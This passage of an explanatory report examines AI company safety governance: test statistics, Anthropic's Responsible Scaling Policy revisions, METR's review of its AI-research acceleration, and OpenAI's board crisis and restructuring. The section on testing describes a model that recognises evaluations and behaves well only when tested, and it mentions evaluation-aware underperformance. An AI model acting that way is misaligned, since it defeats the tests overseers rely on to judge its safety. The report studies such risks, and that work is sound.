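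The result depends on accurate estimates. If criminals made 60 attempts a year instead of 20, safeguards that stopped 90% of them would leave a risk of about 3%, three times the tolerance. The paper suggests structured surveys of experts for making these estimates, but acknowledges that linking capabilities to real-world risk is still difficult.

Someone therefore has to challenge the estimates. The framework divides governance into six categories, which might work like this in the example:

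| Category | Who | Task in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | The executive responsible for cyber risk | Decide whether to release the model, under rules fixed in advance |
| Advice and challenge | The chief risk officer | Question the estimate of 20 attempts a year |
| Culture | All staff, with leaders setting the tone | Report a way around the safeguards that someone finds by accident |
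| Oversight | The board's risk committee | Ask why the company is releasing a model with almost no margin |
| Audit | Internal and external auditors | Repeat the tests of the safeguards |
| Transparency | The company | Disclose the risks and how it manages them, and report incidents |

### How many tests would prove that a model is safe

Tests can show that safeguards stop most attacks, but they cannot easily show that a failure is very rare. Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

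(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If 30 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 10%, which would be enough for the 90% safeguards in the example. After 1,000 trials with no failures, it is probably below 0.3%. To show that the model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 with one. If an expert took ten minutes to check each answer, 300,000 trials would require 50,000 hours of work.

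Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 might not be low enough for a popular model. If people made 10 million dangerous requests a year, that rate would still mean 100 failures.

By the same formula, a company would need about 300 years without a disaster to show from experience alone that it is meeting a tolerance of 1% a year, and its AI model would have to stay the same throughout. Paired thresholds replace this test with smaller ones, but the company then has to trust the risk model that connects them.

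The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred thousand versions of one question are not independent, and real attackers search for the weakest point and share what they find, while testers may never try an approach that works.

A model that behaves differently in tests undermines the calculation more seriously. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise fails as often as in real use. Only a tenth of the trials provide information, so testers need 3 million clean trials to establish a bound of 1 in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. Testers also don't know what share of tests the model recognises, so they can't correct for it.

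The Code's definition of deception covers models that detect an evaluation and underperform, and the Code requires companies to consider how far their tests differ from real conditions. More realistic tests help, but they become harder to build as models get better at noticing small differences between tests and real use.

### Numerical limits, capability thresholds and safety cases

Because tests alone cannot show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough, regulators have to decide what other evidence to accept. The public can understand and debate numerical limits, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. These limits also allow comparisons between companies, and between AI and other dangerous industries. Campos and colleagues warn that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising as models become more capable and safeguards fall behind.

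The main objection to numerical risk limits is that nobody has enough data to estimate the probabilities well. Two competent teams could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and a company that wanted to release a model could adjust its assumptions until its estimate was just under the limit. Aviation has much better data, and its numerical limit still did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

With capability thresholds, developers don't have to estimate how likely a disaster is. They can test what a model can do today and agree in advance on the safeguards it will need when it can do more. This may be why the Code uses thresholds, which also suit its requirement for measurable criteria. But risk also depends on who can use the model. A model that a thousand vetted researchers use is much less dangerous than an equally capable one that anybody can download, even though both are in the same tier.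 Developers also can't tell from a threshold how strong the safeguards need to be unless someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to show that the model is safe, so a lack of evidence counts against releasing it. A safety case can combine test results with other evidence, such as how the company monitors the model and what would happen if a safeguard failed. This other evidence becomes more important as models improve. Campos and colleagues argue that once a model is clearly capable of serious harm, capability tests can no longer show that it is safe, and developers will need positive evidence that it won't cause that harm. In early 2025, they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that could provide strong guarantees of this.

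A well-written safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official 2009 review found that the people preparing its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger. An AI company that has already announced a release date could easily make the same mistake. An independent reviewer who tries to disprove the safety case would provide some protection.

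These approaches work better together. A numerical limit can define how much risk the public accepts, a capability threshold can determine when a company must act, and a safety case can explain why the company's safeguards are strong enough. The Code already requires thresholds and a written justification, but it sets no public limit, so each company only has to show that the risk is acceptable by its own standard. Even a rough limit, such as a 1% annual chance of a disaster that kills a thousand people, would give the AI Office something to compare that standard with.

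### How outside experts have graded company frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares company frameworks with the Code. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had set a numerical risk tolerance or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

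The grades may be out of date, since companies have had a year to revise their frameworks. The graders included Campos and Papadatos, and the criteria resemble a framework the two had already proposed, so a low score partly means that a company had not adopted the graders' approach. It does not show that the company's models are more dangerous than a higher-scoring competitor's. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, well above the highest actual score, so unrealistic standards do not fully explain the low scores.

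## Anthropic: from a fixed ceiling on risk to a weighing of risks and benefits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. For more than two years, the company promised to keep the risk from its models below an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weighing of risks against benefits. In November it announced that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds.

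### The promise in versions 1 and 2

The first version, published in September 2023, relied on if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

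Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to wait, even if its rivals carried on. The policy defined this ceiling on risk in terms of capabilities and safeguards, not as a probability of disaster.

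The details changed several times. Version 1 required tests every three months, and Anthropic once finished them three days late. Anthropic (2026) lists this and other small lapses on its policy page, and concludes that they posed minimal risk and that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because the company had found that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. It also dropped the idea of having the board approve specific tests in advance, and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

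In May 2025, version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users who might get around the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the company still relaxed a requirement at about the time it first had to meet it.

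### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed ceiling

When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, it said the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic gave three reasons for changing the policy.

First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. The tests did not prove that the risk was high either, and by the time a longer laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, no company could achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found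 that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The company could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this scenario has not occurred but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

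The argument holds only if a pause would lead competitors to add more risk than the pause removes. Suppose that a careful developer's models add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless rival's add 1 point, for a total of 1.2. If the careful developer pauses, the rival might gain its customers and take more risks. The pause would increase the total risk if the rival's contribution rose to 1.3 points, but reduce it if the contribution rose only to 1.1. The company has to estimate this effect itself, and it earns more if it decides that a pause would be harmful. Every developer that considers itself the careful one can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

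Anthropic's preferred solution is for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Until then, version 3 has four main parts:

- Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, assess the danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for better safeguards. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as "not hard commitments".
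- Recommendations for the whole industry describe what would keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.
- A few commitments depend on what competitors do.

A fixed ceiling rules out a model that is too dangerous, however useful it is, whereas a company that weighs risks against benefits may accept more risk from a more useful model. Norman Marks, who complained that risk appetite ignores reward, might consider the second approach an improvement, but Anthropic itself estimates both the risks and the benefits.

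### Limits that depend on competitors

The competitor commitments use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it has one or loses its lead |
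| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed |
| It has strong evidence that one competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments are strict, but they cover situations that may rarely arise. Neither applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell how careful the others are. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says that it may pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so, but this wording leaves the choice to its leaders.

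A company may be more willing to honour a limit that depends on competitors than a fixed ceiling, because it would not have to give up its position to a less careful rival. If several developers made similar promises and could verify each other's safeguards, each would have a reason to improve. At present, though, it is harder for Anthropic to establish that the second commitment applies when a competitor discloses little about its safeguards.

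### How far a policy binds the company that can rewrite it

The strongest criticism of version 3 is that it restrains Anthropic only as far as its leaders choose to be restrained. They judge how large the risks and benefits are and propose changes to the policy. Only people who distrust the leaders' judgement need the policy, and it gives them little protection.

One of the weapons thresholds used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop new biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026, version 3.3 changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report found that the company's models may give significant help to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. If so, they might well have met the old one. Anthropic said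 the new wording follows the danger more closely. That may be true, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

The main defence of the change is that the old promise was less binding than it appeared. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author writes in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author expected some readers to regret the loss of "hard commitments", and thought it had been easy to misjudge how binding they were.

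GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, gives a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. It values the new reports and goals, although they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of the reports but now welcomes them, because the August one revealed alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

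The defence explains why the old promise was weak, but doesn't show that the new policy is any stronger. A promise that a company can revise still has some force, because breaking or deleting it is embarrassing. Under the old policy, outsiders could compare Anthropic's actions with its promise. Under version 3, hardly any level of risk would contradict the policy, provided a report included an argument that the benefits were greater. Critics can dispute that argument, but they would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had broken its word.

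### Who decides under version 3.4

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives most decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, mostly learn of decisions afterwards.

| | Approves or decides | Receives |
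|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Each Risk Report, and the plans for development or release that follow from it | The draft report, with comments from staff and any from outsiders |
| Responsible Scaling Officer alone | Relevant decisions on training and deployment; how to interpret the policy | Reports from staff about possible breaches |
| Board | Changes to the policy; any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Other Risk Reports, once approved; quarterly updates on possible breaches |
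| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The choice of outside reviewers; any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Other Risk Reports, once approved; regular briefings |
| Staff | Nothing | The full Risk Report for at least 200 people, and a lightly redacted one for the rest |

In a bank that follows the Financial Stability Board's principles, the directors approve the risk appetite first and managers work within it. Anthropic's directors approve the policy, but it sets no limit on overall risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer therefore decide how much risk is acceptable each time they approve a report, and the board finds out "promptly" afterwards. The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who can dismiss the officer.

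As an exception, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risks that competitors already create. This is sensible, because a company could abuse that argument more easily than any other. But someone has to judge whether the comparison played "a major role", and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

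Anthropic also does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish one after deciding that the model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. Staff could therefore be using a significantly riskier model for weeks before the public hears about it.

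Outside reviewers also comment only after management has approved the report. They receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company says it will try to move the review earlier. About once a year, it also commissions a separate check on whether it followed its own procedures, but this check does not cover whether its decisions were good.

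Anthropic's staff have a better route to their board than Boeing's employees had to theirs. They can report possible breaches anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive the reports does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The board must be told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic also promises not to impose agreements that stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

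These channels work best for reporting breaches of procedure, such as Anthropic skipping an assessment. They work less well for an employee who thinks the assessment was complete but the company is taking far too much risk, because that is an opinion rather than a breach.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

The policy's threshold for automated research concerns AI that helps build better AI. Anthropic worries that such AI could speed up progress so much that other dangerous abilities appear before anyone has prepared for them. An AI system can meet the threshold in two ways.

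The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve at double the previous rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
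- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for an "effective scale-up" of 9 times (3 × 3). Two such years would give 81 times (9 × 9), so a company that doubled its rate of progress would reach 81 times in one year, not 18.

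In this example, AI-driven research would have to speed up by much more than twofold. If computing power still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Researchers' work would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so tripling that progress would require researchers to work as if they were nine times faster. Cotra suggests that the figure at Anthropic may now be about ten, because useful ideas get harder to find, although this is very uncertain.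 By the time a company meets the threshold, it probably depends heavily on AI for its research.

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold twice since version 3.0. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays constant, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

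### The August report and METR's assessment

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already found in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the risk report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough.

In its next report, published in August, Anthropic raised the estimated risk of a model acting against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also said it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, but it was not slowing development in general. On automated research, it said AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not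 yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less certain in the version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

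The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and readers of the public report would not have known how close the company was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

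METR published this review on 5 November along with a much larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

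The public part of the study relies mainly on an index that combines many tests of ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judged the rate to be about twice the earlier one, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

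As with the invented lender's loan refusals, the answer depends on the decision rule, because the upper end of the interval is above 2 but the central estimate is just below it. Anthropic's policy does not specify which of the two figures to use, but it lets the company act on what it expects, so it need not wait for proof.

Outsiders would struggle to detect the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that progress in the public models could look like a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when the figures include models that Anthropic has not released.

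### The redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

If the redacted evidence shows how to automate AI research, publishing it could cause the race that the policy is meant to make safer. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

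A few weeks earlier, METR reviewed the part of the August report on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but removed nothing. The review was a much lighter study, though, based only on the internal report, so it contained less that a competitor could use.

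### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic used an investor filing for its planned public share sale to announce that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the filing, which included a section on the risks of automated research. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

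Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was not certain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The determination is compatible with these assessments because it concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a particular model.

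Acting on expectations is a strength of the policy, because test results show how productive research was some months ago and waiting for them would delay safety decisions. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements. The filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, and METR had to leave out the forecasts it had seen. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, had concluded on 6 November from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

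Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors are among those who need to know, but the threshold is supposed to protect the public, and a paragraph in a share filing is an odd place to inform the public.

### What meeting the threshold triggered

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-equipped attackers;
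- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models;
- test the models systematically for dangerous goals;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all this, subject to review by at least one independent expert.

Most of this was already under way or planned. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, and the policy describes the list as an overview of plans made elsewhere. The recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding and call for a strong argument that nobody, including malicious insiders up to the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not committed to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

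Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training, delay a release or hold a board vote. Under versions 1 and 2, a similar threshold would have required the company to have specific safeguards in place before continuing. Anthropic's February change therefore had a practical effect by November.

The threshold could still trigger two firmer duties. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and the company said Mythos 5.2 did not. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead also covers models it will "imminently" develop. That promise would require clear evidence that no competitor is close, which is hard to obtain when companies keep their strongest models private.

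On 10 November, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its next Risk Report is due by about mid-February 2027 and should make clear whether the company thinks either duty applies.

The announcement also exposed a conflict between the policy and the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The threshold is therefore a warning about something the company is trying to achieve. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose visibility into some of its own processes, which could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". If that happened, the chief executive might still hold every formal power in the policy but no longer know enough to use those powers.

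### Who could stop a release against management's wishes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes who will control the company once its shares are on sale. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

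| Holder | Votes |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes the majority of the board |
| The seven founders, through one share held by a joint company | 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
| Employees other than the founders | A special class of shares, with votes on a few matters only |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9% |

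Public shareholders could not stop a release. Shareholders do not normally vote on products, and even if they all voted against one, the founders would outvote them. They could sue the directors for neglecting a critical risk, as Boeing's shareholders did. But a board that had read a detailed Risk Report and accepted its reasoning would have made a business decision, and Delaware's courts rarely hold directors liable for those.

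The Responsible Scaling Officer has the most direct power, because the policy requires the officer's approval for relevant decisions. A refusal would block a release only while the chief executive respected the policy and kept the officer in the job. Employees can report a breach to the board, but they cannot stop anything themselves.

The board could order management to hold a model back, or replace the chief executive. It supervises the company, so it could do either without authorization in the policy. But it might struggle to learn of a problem in time, because it normally receives a Risk Report only after management has approved it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. However, the trust elects the majority, so directors who do not owe their seats to the founders could outvote them.

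The trust has no veto over releases. If the board refused to act, the trust could remove the directors it had elected and choose others who would. This is a considerable power, but finding and appointing new directors could take weeks, while a company can release a finished model in a day. If the directors believed the trust would remove them, the threat might get them to act sooner.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust takes fuller control only after enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not set up specifically for AI safety. When The Next Web reported on the August risk report, the trust had not used its new power to demand an outside review of a risk report.

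Anthropic has held back a powerful model at least once, in August, but nothing public suggests that anyone had to overrule management for that to happen. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both wanted to release a model, only a majority of the directors would have clear authority inside the company to stop it. Outside the company, regulators may have more force. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic meets California's legal requirements through a separate document, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law.

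## OpenAI: formal authority and the power to use it

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had the kind of conflict that Anthropic's structure has not yet faced. On 17 November 2023, its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him agreed to leave the board.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

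OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control. The board's duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The subsidiary advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board.

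Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the president, lost his position as chair and resigned the same day.

The directors had the legal power to do this, but over the weekend investors pressed them to reverse the decision, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

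If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff while its former researchers built the same technology at Microsoft. On 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman also made concessions. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and he accepted an investigation.

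### What the directors did not know

Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said management had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She also said Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection.

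OpenAI's management may have had an innocent reason for not telling the board about ChatGPT. The company launched it as a research preview, using a type of model it already sold to software developers, and few people there expected it to attract much attention. But a board that hears only what management considers important will miss anything management wrongly considers unimportant, as Blue Bell's directors did.

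The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side. OpenAI returned Altman to the board when it announced these findings.

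The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both describe a breakdown of trust. Toner's complaint was that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them. They had reason to worry about this even if they had not found a dangerous product, because they would have had no reliable way of finding one. The remaining disagreement is over whether their distrust justified dismissing him. Outsiders cannot settle that from a summary published by a board that was created by the deal for Altman's return.

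### Power, information and the cost of acting

The crisis shows that a board needs more than legal authority. To command a company's AI in practice, it needs:

- legal power: the law and the company's own rules allow it to stop a system or replace the people who run it;
- information: it learns about a danger early enough, and in enough detail, to know when to act;
- the ability to bear the cost: it can use its power without destroying the organisation or having to back down.

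OpenAI's board had full legal power, but it lacked some of the information it needed and had almost no ability to withstand the consequences of using that power. The hypothetical bank in Singapore could stop its refund agent because it had kept 15 clerks, and Zillow could close its house-buying business because its advertising made money. OpenAI's directors had no comparable fallback. They appointed Mira Murati interim chief executive, but she soon joined the effort to bring Altman back.

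The board may simply have prepared badly. It gave Microsoft almost no notice, and it never showed employees the evidence against a popular leader. With a lasting successor and a convincing explanation, it might have kept enough staff to survive. Toner has said that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. Both points may be right, since the secrecy that made the dismissal possible also made its consequences harder for the board to survive.

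What a board risks by using its authority also depends on which power it uses. Few employees would resign because a model came out a month late. A board that can delay one release, and has done so before, is in a much stronger position than one that can only do nothing or dismiss the chief executive.

### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect charitable assets in their states, could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

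- The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
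- The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee can therefore halt a release. This power is more explicit than that of Anthropic's trust, which would have to replace directors to stop one. The chair's right to information addresses Toner's main complaint, although it covers only what management gives the company's board.

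It is harder for an agreement to ensure that the Foundation can bear the cost of a halt. The Foundation's wealth now depends on OpenAI's share price. At the 2025 valuation, a halt that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost the Foundation about $6.5 billion, which it could otherwise spend on its charitable work. The Foundation's board and the company's board also had almost the same members at first, so the company's directors were largely overseeing themselves. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not also sit on the company's board.

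Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until the company met certain safety conditions. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help members speak freely, but it prevents the public from knowing whether the committee uses its power.

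### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's frontier safety framework. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. The roles in a release decision are as follows:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments | Recommends the type and level of safeguards |
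| The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Approves or rejects the recommendation, decides on release, and accepts the remaining risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees these decisions, and can require safeguards or halt a release |

OpenAI cannot release a model until the chief executive or a delegate approves it, which makes the chief executive a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms. The committee is a "switch", because OpenAI can release a model without any action by the committee. The committee therefore has to learn of a problem before the release date.

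The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no probability, so someone has to judge what is sufficient each time.

Parts of the Preparedness Framework also bind OpenAI only as internal policy. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI said there that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

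### The first model at the Critical level

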